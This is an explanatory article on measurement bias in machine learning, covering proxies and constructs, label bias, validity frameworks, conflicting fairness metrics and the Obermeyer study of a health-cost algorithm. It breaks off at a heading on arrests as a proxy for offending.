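# Measurement bias in machine learning: proxies, constructs and unequal measurement

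## What measurement bias is: constructs, proxies and unequal measurement

Measurement bias in machine learning is a source of harm that arises when a model's data poorly reflect what its users care about, or reflect it better for some groups of people than for others. The problem is common because what people care about is often impossible to record. For example, a health-care programme might use medical bills to identify its sickest patients, and a court might use arrest records to predict who will commit another crime. Educational testers have argued over a version of the problem since the 1960s. In machine learning, two papers from 2021 set out the main frameworks. One follows a model from data collection to use, and the other borrows measurement theory from the social sciences.

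*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) begins with two hypothetical models that fail women. A medical researcher trains a model on a hospital's past records to detect heart attacks, but it misses them more often in women. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she collects more examples and retrains the model, which improves. A co-worker who is hiring lab technicians builds a model to predict candidates' suitability from their résumés, using human ratings of earlier candidates. The model seldom picks women. He also collects many more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the problem is in the ratings and the new examples are rated the same way.

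A feature is a piece of information that a model takes as input, such as a line of the résumé. A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here the rating. The employer wants to know whether an applicant is suitable for the job, and suitability is a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly. The rating is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct, as a credit score stands in for creditworthiness. A construct's operationalization is the choice of how to measure it, together with the assumptions that choice makes.

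The hiring model has label bias, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the true one. Label bias is hard for developers to notice because they usually test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that a model can pass such tests when it is accurate about the proxy but wrong about the target. The co-worker could test his model on held-out data and get an excellent result despite this bias.

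The heart-attack part of the story works only if the hospital's labels are right. In a real hospital, the label "suffered a heart attack" is a diagnosis, so if doctors miss heart attacks in women, the improved model learns to miss the same ones.

### How a proxy goes wrong

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways measurement bias can arise, one of which is that a proxy oversimplifies its construct. For example, a college that wants to admit students who will be successful may predict only their grades, because grades are the only label it has. But success has many aspects, and its signs differ across parts of the population.

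The method of measurement can also vary between groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that uses error counts as a proxy for the quality of work at several factories, but monitors one factory more strictly than the rest. If workers at two factories each make ten errors per thousand parts, and inspectors catch nine at the strictly monitored factory and three at the other, the recorded error rates differ threefold even though the quality is the same. Collecting more data in the same way would make the estimates of the recorded rates more precise, but no closer to the true rate. Managers may also respond to the higher recorded rate by sending more inspectors to the factory that already has the most, which produces more recorded errors and seems to justify their decision.

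Measurement can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. A diagnosis often serves as a proxy for having a condition, but doctors misdiagnose or underdiagnose some groups more than others. Suresh and Guttag point to gender and racial disparities in the diagnosis of conditions that involve judging a patient's pain.

The factory and clinic cases overlap, since uneven inspection also makes measurement unevenly accurate. Distinguishing them still helps an investigator know where to look. At the factory, somebody chose different procedures for different sites, which the inspection schedule would reveal, whereas the clinic's procedure may be identical on paper. Both are cases of differential measurement, in which the relation between construct and proxy differs between groups.

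### Where measurement bias sits

Suresh and Guttag also write the whole process as a chain of mappings. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the constructs that the features and the label should capture, and let $X'$ and $Y'$ be their proxies in the dataset. A mapping $r$ takes $X$ to $X'$, and a mapping $t$ takes $Y$ to $Y'$. A sampling function $s$ selects people from the target population for the dataset. The developer wants to learn a function from $X$ to $Y$ but learns one from $X'$ to $Y'$.

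Measurement bias is a fault in $r$ or $t$. Writing $A$ for the group a person belongs to, differential measurement of the label means that

$$P(Y' \mid Y, A=a) \neq P(Y' \mid Y, A=b),$$

so that two people with the same true outcome have different chances of a given recorded outcome.

Historical bias is a fault in the world, in how $X$ and $Y$ are distributed across the population. It would remain even with perfect measurement and sampling. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words learned from large bodies of text. They associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because the texts do. Representation bias is a fault in $s$ or in the choice of target population. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, come from the United States and 1% from China. A model trained on it does worse on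 pictures of some subjects, such as bridegrooms, when the pictures come from Pakistan or India.

The notation helps in choosing a repair. Collecting more data changes $s$ but leaves $r$ and $t$ as they were. It can cure representation bias, as it did for the heart-attack model, but repairing measurement bias requires changing how the data are measured. Suresh and Guttag cite a project that analysed Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts, because phrases that look like threats to an outsider were sometimes a local rapper's lyrics.

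In practice, it is often unclear whether a gap between groups reflects measurement bias or historical bias. If female lab technicians get lower ratings than male ones, the raters may have marked the women down, which is measurement bias. Or earlier discrimination may have kept women out of the relevant training, so that fewer of them have the skills, which is historical bias. The ratings alone are compatible with both explanations. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, quotes the 2014 edition of the American testing profession's standards, according to which most gaps may be some mixture of real difference and bias. Suk argues that statistical associations cannot separate the two even with unlimited data, and recommends a causal diagram. In the diagram for a test question, one path runs from a person's group to ability and from ability to the answer, and another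 runs directly from group to answer. Only the direct path is bias in the question. The diagram helps clarify the disagreement, but the conclusion still depends on drawing it correctly and on judging that ability is a legitimate reason for groups to differ.

### Measurement modeling

Suresh and Guttag list measurement bias as one of seven sources of harm, but Jacobs and Wallach (2021) give it a more central role. In *Measurement and Fairness*, they argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come directly from mismatches between a construct and its operationalization. In their view, computer scientists overlook these mismatches because they tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing. They propose using measurement modeling, a social science method that involves writing down how a construct relates to what is observed, so that the assumptions can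 be checked.

Height is their simplest case. If $h$ is a person's true height, the $n$th measurement of it is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. With a decent ruler it is reasonable to assume that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and then the average of many measurements approaches $h$. Even here there are choices to make. Shoes do not count towards a person's height in the usual sense, but they may matter to someone designing a doorway, and for a person who uses a wheelchair the sitting height may be the relevant one.

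Now suppose the heights come from profiles on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, and men overstate it by more. The error now centres on an amount $b_g$ that depends on gender $g$, rather than on zero, so the average of many reports approaches $h + b_g$. Averaging removes the random part of an error but not the systematic part, which is why more data did not help the hiring model.

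Most constructs of interest are harder to measure than height. Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position relative to others, and the easiest way to measure it is to use income as a proxy. This assumes that status is some known function of income (in the crudest model, equal to it) and that the records of income are correct. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Jacobs and Wallach recount a case, reported by Human Rights Watch, in which the timing of paydays distorted the measurement of income. Universal Credit, the British benefits system, added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window, so a person who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

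Their third case is teacher effectiveness. Many American school districts use value-added models, which use changes in test scores to estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' progress. One widely used model is the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS. It treats a pupil's score as the average for that subject, grade and year plus the effects of the pupil's present and past teachers, each weighted by their share of teaching time. The formula does not include any other factors in the pupil's life.

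### Reliability and the seven aspects of validity

Social scientists check such assumptions in two ways. The first is to assess construct reliability, the degree to which a measure gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach consider test–retest reliability the kind most relevant to fairness. A measure has it if measuring an unchanged construct again later gives about the same answer.

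Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher, received a value-added score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Clifford (2012) reports in *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief* that he taught the same grade in the same school both years, with the same curriculum and many of the same lessons. The scores were percentile ranks, which exaggerate small differences among teachers near the middle, but this hardly explains a move from one end of the scale to the other. Although this is only one teacher's experience, the city's own margins of error were, by Clifford's account, 35 percentage points for mathematics and 53 for English, so large swings were to be expected.

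An unreliable measure is noisy. A reliable one can still be consistently wrong, and that is the concern of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture and is fit for its use. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

- Face validity: the results look plausible. Income ranks a chief executive above a barista, as a measure of status should. A teacher's leap from 6 to 96 fails even this check.
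- Content validity: the operationalization covers the whole construct and nothing foreign to it. This involves asking whether people agree on what the construct is, whether the right ingredients are present, and whether the model combines them correctly. Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so it ranks a rich artist with low earnings too low.
- Convergent validity: the results agree with those of other measures that have already earned trust. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low value-added score and excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents.
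- Discriminant validity: the results do not track other constructs more closely than they should. Status has some relation to gender and a much closer one to race in the United States. A measure of status that correlated perfectly with gender, or not at all with race, would be suspect.
- Predictive validity: the results predict related things that played no part in the measurement. Income should give some indication of what people buy, at least at the top and bottom of the scale.
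- Hypothesis validity: the results support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct. People of lower status tend to have worse health, and income mostly bears this out. Students from wealthy families are an exception, with low incomes and good health, and the exception points back to the missing ingredient of wealth.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the measure are acceptable. Districts have used value-added scores to decide whether teachers keep their jobs, and teachers have responded by teaching to the test. EVAAS also gave consistently lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white and poorer pupils.

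Some of these checks provide stronger evidence than others. Agreement between two measures is weak evidence of validity if both have the same flaw. The EVAAS pattern could have arisen without a flaw in the measure, if more effective teachers chose other schools. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect existing inequalities, but the scores alone cannot establish which explanation is right. Validity is a matter of degree, and critical reasoning has to support it.

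In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply the same seven aspects to tests of generative AI. They concede that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, but they ask for stronger evidence where the stakes are higher and a fresh check whenever someone uses a measure in a new setting. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws on the same framework to examine language models that grade other models' work.

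Coston has tried to replace judgement with a statistical test for one of the seven, discriminant validity. The test compares how well a model predicts acceptable outcomes with how well it predicts something it should not be predicting, such as race. Coston first calibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, so that cases with a score of 0.7, for example, have that outcome seven times in ten. In data on American law students, a model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict first-year grades passed the test for gender but failed it for race.

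Not passing the test is inconclusive by design, and this result needs extra caution because race was easy to predict well in this dataset, whatever the model had learned. The data record 93% of the students as white, and calibration does not cancel that imbalance. A constant guess that uses no information about any student has an average log loss (a standard penalty for wrong predictions) of about 0.25 on a 93-to-7 split, compared with 0.69 on an even split, such as grades above or below the median.

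### Fairness as a contested construct

Coston also notes that a model can satisfy the usual fairness criteria, which compare its performance across groups, and still predict the wrong quantity. Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a construct that such criteria are meant to measure. They call fairness essentially contested, meaning that people hold different and sometimes incompatible ideas of what it is. Two fairness metrics may therefore give conflicting results because they measure different things.

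The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its critics wanted error-rate balance, which requires the score to make each kind of mistake equally often in each group. Its makers defended it on the basis of predictive parity, which requires people marked as high risk to reoffend at the same rate in each group. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, as do 20 of 100 in group B. A score flags 50 people in A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in B, 16 of them correctly. Flags are correct 80% of the time in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But the score wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in B (5%), so error-rate balance fails. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic score can satisfy both criteria.

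Jacobs and Wallach see a choice of values in deciding whether a score should mean the same thing for everyone or whether its errors should be spread evenly. They object that debating this in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people the scores affect most. They also see a choice of values in the older debate between group fairness and individual fairness (treating similar people similarly), because somebody has to decide what makes two people similar.

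They are right that the choice depends on values, but values don't explain the whole disagreement. The 50 and the 20 in the example are counts of recorded reoffending. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between those counts is due to measurement bias, and the two metrics conflict partly because the data are bad.

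## What theory shows about predicting a mismeasured label

To quantify the effect of unequal recording, suppose that groups A and B are the same size, 20% of each group has some illness, and the same symptoms carry the same risk in both. Doctors record 90% of the cases in A and 60% of those in B, missing cases at random within each group, and they never record the illness in a healthy person. The recorded rates are then 18% in A and 12% in B.

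If a model is trained on these records with enough data to learn every pattern in them, and the features reveal a person's group, the model's score is the true risk multiplied by that group's recording rate. A person with a true risk of 50% scores 0.45 in A and 0.30 in B. If a clinic treats everyone who scores at least 0.40, a patient in A needs a true risk of 44% to qualify (0.40 ÷ 0.90), and a patient in B needs 67% (0.40 ÷ 0.60). Yet the model is perfectly calibrated to the records. Of the people who score 0.30, exactly 30% have the illness on record in either group. A developer who checks the scores against the records will find nothing wrong and will attribute the low scores in B to a lower rate of illness there.

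### When the model cannot infer group

Suppose instead that the features reveal nothing about group. The two people then have identical features, so they both get a score of 0.375, the average of 0.45 and 0.30. This score is too low by the same amount for both, and ranking patients by score still ranks them by true risk.

But to an auditor who compares the scores with the records, the model will seem to overpredict for B, because only 30% of people in B who score 0.375 have the illness on record. The obvious correction, recalibrating each group separately, lowers B's score to 0.30, raises the other group's to 0.45, and creates the harm that the model had avoided.

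Some audits would still work. Because doctors miss cases at random within each group, the recorded cases in each group are a fair sample of the real ones. An auditor who compared the share of recorded cases the clinic treats in each group would correctly find that the model with access to group neglects B. But this audit fails if doctors in B mostly miss mild cases, because the recorded cases would then be unusually severe.

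In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) produced a similar problem with photographs, which they call the biased ruler effect. They shrank the face outlines in a share of the women's pictures, trained models to outline faces using the altered data, and kept the original outlines to measure the true error. When they raised that share from half to three-quarters, the gap between men and women on a standard overlap score fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the originals.

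They also tried penalising the model for unequal error rates, computed from the altered outlines. When half the women's outlines were altered, the true gap was 5.7 points with the penalty and 5.5 without it. On pictures of skin lesions, the same penalty narrowed the true gap from 19.6 points to 13.9, so a penalty computed from biased labels can sometimes help.

Another option is to require equal selection rates, which doesn't involve the records. This would work for A and B, and it worked in a simulation of lending in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), where the recorded label was off by the same amount for everyone in a group. But the work describes this success as an artefact of that simple set-up. The fairness constraints that relied on the recorded label failed regardless of how the simulation produced the bias.

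### Why the records cannot settle the matter

Equal selection rates are appropriate for A and B because the illness is equally common in both, but nobody could learn that from the records. A recorded rate of 12% in B could mean that 20% of people are ill and doctors diagnose 60% of them. It could also mean that 12% are ill and doctors diagnose them all, in which case a score of 0.30 in B is correct. Statisticians call this an identification problem because both cases produce the same records, and so the same value for any statistic computed from them.

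Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If doctors never record the illness falsely, the true rate in B is at least 12%. If a separate survey also showed that they catch at least half of the cases, the true rate would be between 12% and 24%.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build this kind of knowledge into the model. Their diabetes example has the same structure as A and B, in that diagnoses are missed more often among people without health insurance and no one is falsely diagnosed. They treat the disease as an unobserved quantity that varies in severity, and assume that an uninsured person needs worse symptoms to get a diagnosis. They use public health research on the prevalence of diabetes to estimate roughly how much worse the symptoms must be. Their predictions were more accurate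 and more equitable than those of an ordinary regression on diagnoses.

The improvement depends on the quality of the outside figures. Where those are weak, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under a range of assumptions to see how much the predictions change. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that held-out data cannot test the assumptions, because the true outcome is missing there too.

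Guerdan and colleagues list mismeasured outcomes as one of five biases that can affect a label. The others are intervention effects (past decisions changed the outcome), selective labels (the outcome is known only for some people, such as defendants a judge released), selection bias (past decisions favoured certain kinds of people) and confounding (unrecorded factors influenced both the decision and the outcome).

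Some methods look for bad labels without clean ones for comparison. Parikh and colleagues flag labels that disagree with a confident prediction from a model trained on other parts of the data. In the face pictures, the rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% with no alteration to 15.0% with half the outlines altered. But the signal weakened when they altered every woman's outline, because the model had learned the altered style. The method detects inconsistency, and a bias that affects a whole group evenly may produce little of it.

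### Errors in features and errors in labels

A mismeasured feature is easier to deal with, provided the label is accurate. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine a Black and a white defendant who have made the same number of drug sales. The Black defendant is likely to have more drug arrests, so a model that counts arrests rates him as the higher risk. If the label correctly records who reoffends, adding race to the features solves the problem, because the model can then learn to give drug arrests less weight for Black defendants, for whom they are weaker evidence of risk.

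*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives an employment example in which "days worked in the past three years" serves as a proxy for job stability and counts against women who took maternity leave. If the label is sound, adding gender as a feature would help here too. But recording the leave itself would be better, because adding gender would also raise the scores of women who took no leave.

When the label is mismeasured, adding group membership can do the opposite, as it did when it moved the scores from 0.375 to 0.45 and 0.30. A developer therefore has to know if the error is in the features, the label or both before deciding whether to include group membership. In criminal justice it is often in both, because arrests serve as features and as the label.

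Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning. They mainly advise choosing labels less affected by it, such as arrests for violent crime instead of drug crime. They are also wary of discarding information, because a bank that scores applicants only by postcode can have perfectly calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people who live in poor areas.

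### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers commonly assume that more features can only help, since a model can ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can fail when the label is a proxy. Let $Y$ be the true outcome and $Y'$ the recorded one. A simple model predicts $Y'$ from features $X$, giving $\hat{Y}_X = E[Y' \mid X]$. A fuller model also uses an extra feature $Z$, giving $\hat{Y}_{X,Z} = E[Y' \mid X, Z]$. Their theorem gives the change in average squared error on the truth when a developer adds $Z$:

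$$E[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}-Y)^2]-E[(\hat{Y}_X-Y)^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X,Z)]-2E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},Y\mid X)].$$

The difference between the two variance terms is how much $Z$ improves prediction of the records. It is never negative, and it is the only part of the equation a developer can see. But it counts against $Z$ in the equation, because it also equals the extra spread that $Z$ introduces among the predictions for people with the same $X$. The covariance term measures how much that spread varies with the true outcome. $Z$ therefore helps only if, on average, the true outcome shifts by more than half as much as the prediction does. With a perfect label the two shift equally, so extra features help.

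In the example of A and B, let $Z$ be the group. For the two people with a true risk of 50%, adding group raises one score by 0.075 and lowers the other by the same amount, while their true risks stay the same. The average squared distance between score and true risk rises from 0.0156 to 0.0213. This increase is $0.075^2$, which follows from the theorem because the covariance is zero. All of the added error is in B, since the score in A moves closer to the true risk.

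Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for a single extra feature that enters the prediction linearly. The developer should leave the feature out if, among people who are alike on $X$, it is unrelated to the truth or is related to the truth in one direction and to the record in the other. When the errors in the label are pure noise, independent of all the features, the usual advice to use more information holds.

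In their main example, a court wants to predict crime but has only arrests to learn from, and is considering whether to add neighbourhood to a model that already uses past arrests. Suppose that heavy policing makes an arrest more likely for any given offence, and that where people live has little effect on how they behave. If two defendants have the same number of past arrests, the one from a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour, so he will probably commit fewer offences in future too. But the police will keep watching his neighbourhood and are more likely to arrest him again, so adding neighbourhood to the model raises his score when it should lower it.

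They turn this story into linear equations, in which $\beta$ is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour and the other three parameters are all 0.4. When $\beta$ is zero, the equations imply that, among people with the same past arrests, one standard deviation more policing raises expected future arrests by 0.37 standard deviations and lowers expected offending by 0.08. Neighbourhood improves predictions of crime only when $\beta$ reaches about 0.38, so it can be moderately linked to crime and still make the predictions worse.

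For a more realistic test, they used data on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. The data recorded rearrests but not actual offending, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who offends above a random person who doesn't. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. The model with location did better if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. A court can learn from these results which assumption matters, but not whether it is true.

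The health data that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reuse contain a measure of need as well as cost. They compared a model that predicted future costs from 150 variables with one that used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic variables such as race. For every size of care programme they considered, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more people who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of the real records, made to protect privacy, and a count of chronic diseases presumably misses some illness in people who seldom see a doctor. Even so, this is better evidence than the arrest data, because the models could be checked against recorded illness without assuming who was in need.

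Modelling the measurement process is a better repair than leaving a feature out if enough is known about the errors. Using the same arrest equations, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that such a model predicted behaviour better than dropping neighbourhood did. But it requires reasonable values for quantities that nobody observes, whereas the rule for dropping a feature requires knowing only the direction of a relationship.

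### Too few people, or the wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared label bias with the more familiar problem of having too little training data from a group. Using seven well-known datasets, they removed part of the disadvantaged group from the training data in some runs, and in others kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. Changing 20% of those labels is equivalent to doctors recording every case in A and 80% of the cases in B.

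They then tested the models on data with the original labels and measured the gap between the groups in the share of positive cases that each model found. The table gives this gap for five of their eight comparisons. The last column is the AUC of a model that predicts group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Data and groups | No change | 80% of group removed | 20% of labels changed | 80% of labels changed | How well features reveal group |
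|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

Removing most of the group had little effect. Changing its labels had a large effect where the features reveal group membership and a much smaller one where they don't, as the example of A and B suggests. Label bias did less damage when Ceccon and colleagues deleted the features most closely related to group membership.

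Representation still matters. Removing a group does little harm when a model can learn what it needs from everyone else, but the pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan and India show that it sometimes can't. The original labels may also already be biased, so the experiments measure the effect of adding more bias. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when 20% of a group's labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The evidence for this is weak. The gap shrank in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation.

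Ceccon and colleagues also propose a "data bias profile", a short set of numbers describing a dataset. It reports the difference in size between the groups, how well the features reveal group membership, and how much better a model separates positive from negative cases in one group than in the other. The last number is meant as a sign of label bias, and it rose when they changed labels, though barely in the reoffending data. Because it is computed from the records, it cannot distinguish a group with missed cases from a group with fewer cases. They accept that making this distinction may be impossible, and they offer the profile for comparing datasets, without a threshold for too much bias.

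### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

Coston's test of discriminant validity also doesn't require the true label. Like a placebo trial, it checks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. The test starts by assuming that the model predicts an impermissible outcome, such as race, at least as well as it predicts a permitted one. The model passes only if the data give strong evidence against that assumption. When there are several permitted outcomes, Coston ranks each person's prediction errors across all the outcomes and checks whether the errors for the impermissible outcome tend to rank as larger than chance would explain.

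For the law students, the model passed for gender but not for race. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7% of students, and race was the best predicted for 91%. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide race from an adversary that tried to guess it, also failed for race. Both models would have passed easily without the separate calibration for each outcome. The 91% figure is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because it is close to the share of students recorded as white, and that imbalance makes race easy to predict.

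Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, with rearrest within two years as the permitted outcome. COMPAS narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. It failed by a wide margin for being under 25, with a p-value of about 1. Among the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, 73% were rearrested and only 33% were under 25, so the age result doesn't mean that COMPAS simply picks out young people. Under-25s are a minority, so a similar imbalance probably explains part of the result.

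Passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS measures crime. As Coston says, a model can predict rearrest better than it predicts race even if rearrest is a poor proxy for offending. The imbalance can also help a model pass. In the example of A and B, 15% of people have the illness on record, so a constant guess has a log loss of about 0.42 for the record and 0.69 for group. If true risks vary widely within each group, the scores overlap and predict group poorly. The model that requires a true risk of 44% in A and 67% in B would then pass.

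## Studies of systems and instruments in use: health costs, arrests and blood oxygen

A second measurement of the same people or events can help show how well a proxy tracks its construct in each group. Researchers have made such comparisons for health-care costs, arrests and blood-oxygen readings. In the best known, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care.

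### Equal scores, unequal illness

The algorithm selects people for high-risk care management, which gives patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. This one predicts a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for the program.

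Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers can usually see only an algorithm's outputs, but this team also had the algorithm's inputs and the label it was trained to predict. They could link each score to the patient's diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs, and so compare the health of people with the same score.

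At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients. These measurements are a useful check because they do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis.

To estimate how the gap affected enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation that kept the number of places fixed. It gave a White patient's place above the cut-off to a Black patient below it if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

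No real algorithm could make these swaps, because they depend on how ill people turned out to be. The simulation also gives no places to sick White patients below the cut-off, some of whom would deserve one. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of the gap than as the share of Black patients a fair programme would have.

### Why the scores looked accurate

A developer who checked the scores against costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and costs were also close in the top 5% of scores. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, or $1,144 less when the specific conditions were the same. An accurate prediction of cost therefore tends to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient. Leaving out race did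 not prevent this, because the inputs included the previous year's costs, which are lower for patients who got less care.

Average costs would also have been misleading. Black patients cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. They cost less only when compared with equally ill white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the $1,801 difference in costs. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments, even with insurance. Discrimination and lower trust in the health system may also reduce the care that Black patients get. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black. The hospital's data can't be used to determine how much of the difference each reason explains.

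In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, cost has face validity as a measure of health, since sicker people cost more to treat on average. It lacks convergent validity because it disagrees with other measures of health in a way that depends on race. Its content validity is also poor because it reflects access to care as well as illness. Using it also had unacceptable consequences, because sicker Black patients lost places to healthier White patients.

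### Choosing another label

There were reasons for choosing cost. The programme exists partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might seem to offer the largest savings. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. For a hospital that cared only about total spending, cost would be the target itself rather than a proxy.

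But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care. Even a hospital that wants to save money should therefore care more about avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, each with a different label and none with race as an input. For each model, they then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients outside the training data. The table gives each group's share of all costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and the percentage of the group that was Black.

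| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the group. The new group accounts for less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost, so a hospital that wants to prevent emergencies would lose very little by changing the label.

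None of the three labels measures how much the programme would help a patient. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, which may be false for someone whose five conditions are already under control. Who would benefit most is a causal question, and answering it well would probably require a trial that offered places at random. The study is strong evidence that the algorithm misjudged who was ill, but weaker evidence that a different ranking would make patients healthier.

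Doctors could have corrected for the scores, since they had a say in enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among people with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with a small correction, but a difference this size could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the people with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made the enrolled group 26.9% Black.

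After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. However, the number of chronic conditions was close to what had gone into the new label, so blood tests would have been a stricter test of the change.

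It is less clear how far the rest of the industry has followed. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems are adopting AI faster than the governance they need to detect inequity, and offers their leaders an equity checklist to use before they buy a tool. The article is a viewpoint and not a new audit.

### Keeping the cost label and adjusting for race

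The synthetic health data that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reused came from Obermeyer's team. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) used the same data to test whether adjusting for race could correct the bias from using cost as the label. They added race to the inputs of a model that predicted cost. At the cut-off for referral to a doctor, Black and White patients with the same score then had equal costs, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. In the earlier example, adding group membership harmed patients in B in the same way.

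The model in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) took race into account during training but then scored everyone as if they were of the same race. This slightly reduced the gap in chronic conditions. A larger improvement came from replacing cost with an estimate of health that combined eight proxies, including blood pressure, blood sugar, costs and the number of chronic conditions. The model treated health as an unobserved quantity that influences all eight.

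This also allowed a comparison of the proxies. At equal estimated health, costs were 21.9% higher for White patients than for Black patients. The number of chronic conditions also differed by race, which casts doubt on Mhasawade and colleagues' assumption that it is an unbiased measure of health. The combined estimate depends on how the proxies relate to one another, so it cannot detect an error that they all share, such as missing information about people who never see a doctor.

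### Arrest as a proxy for offending

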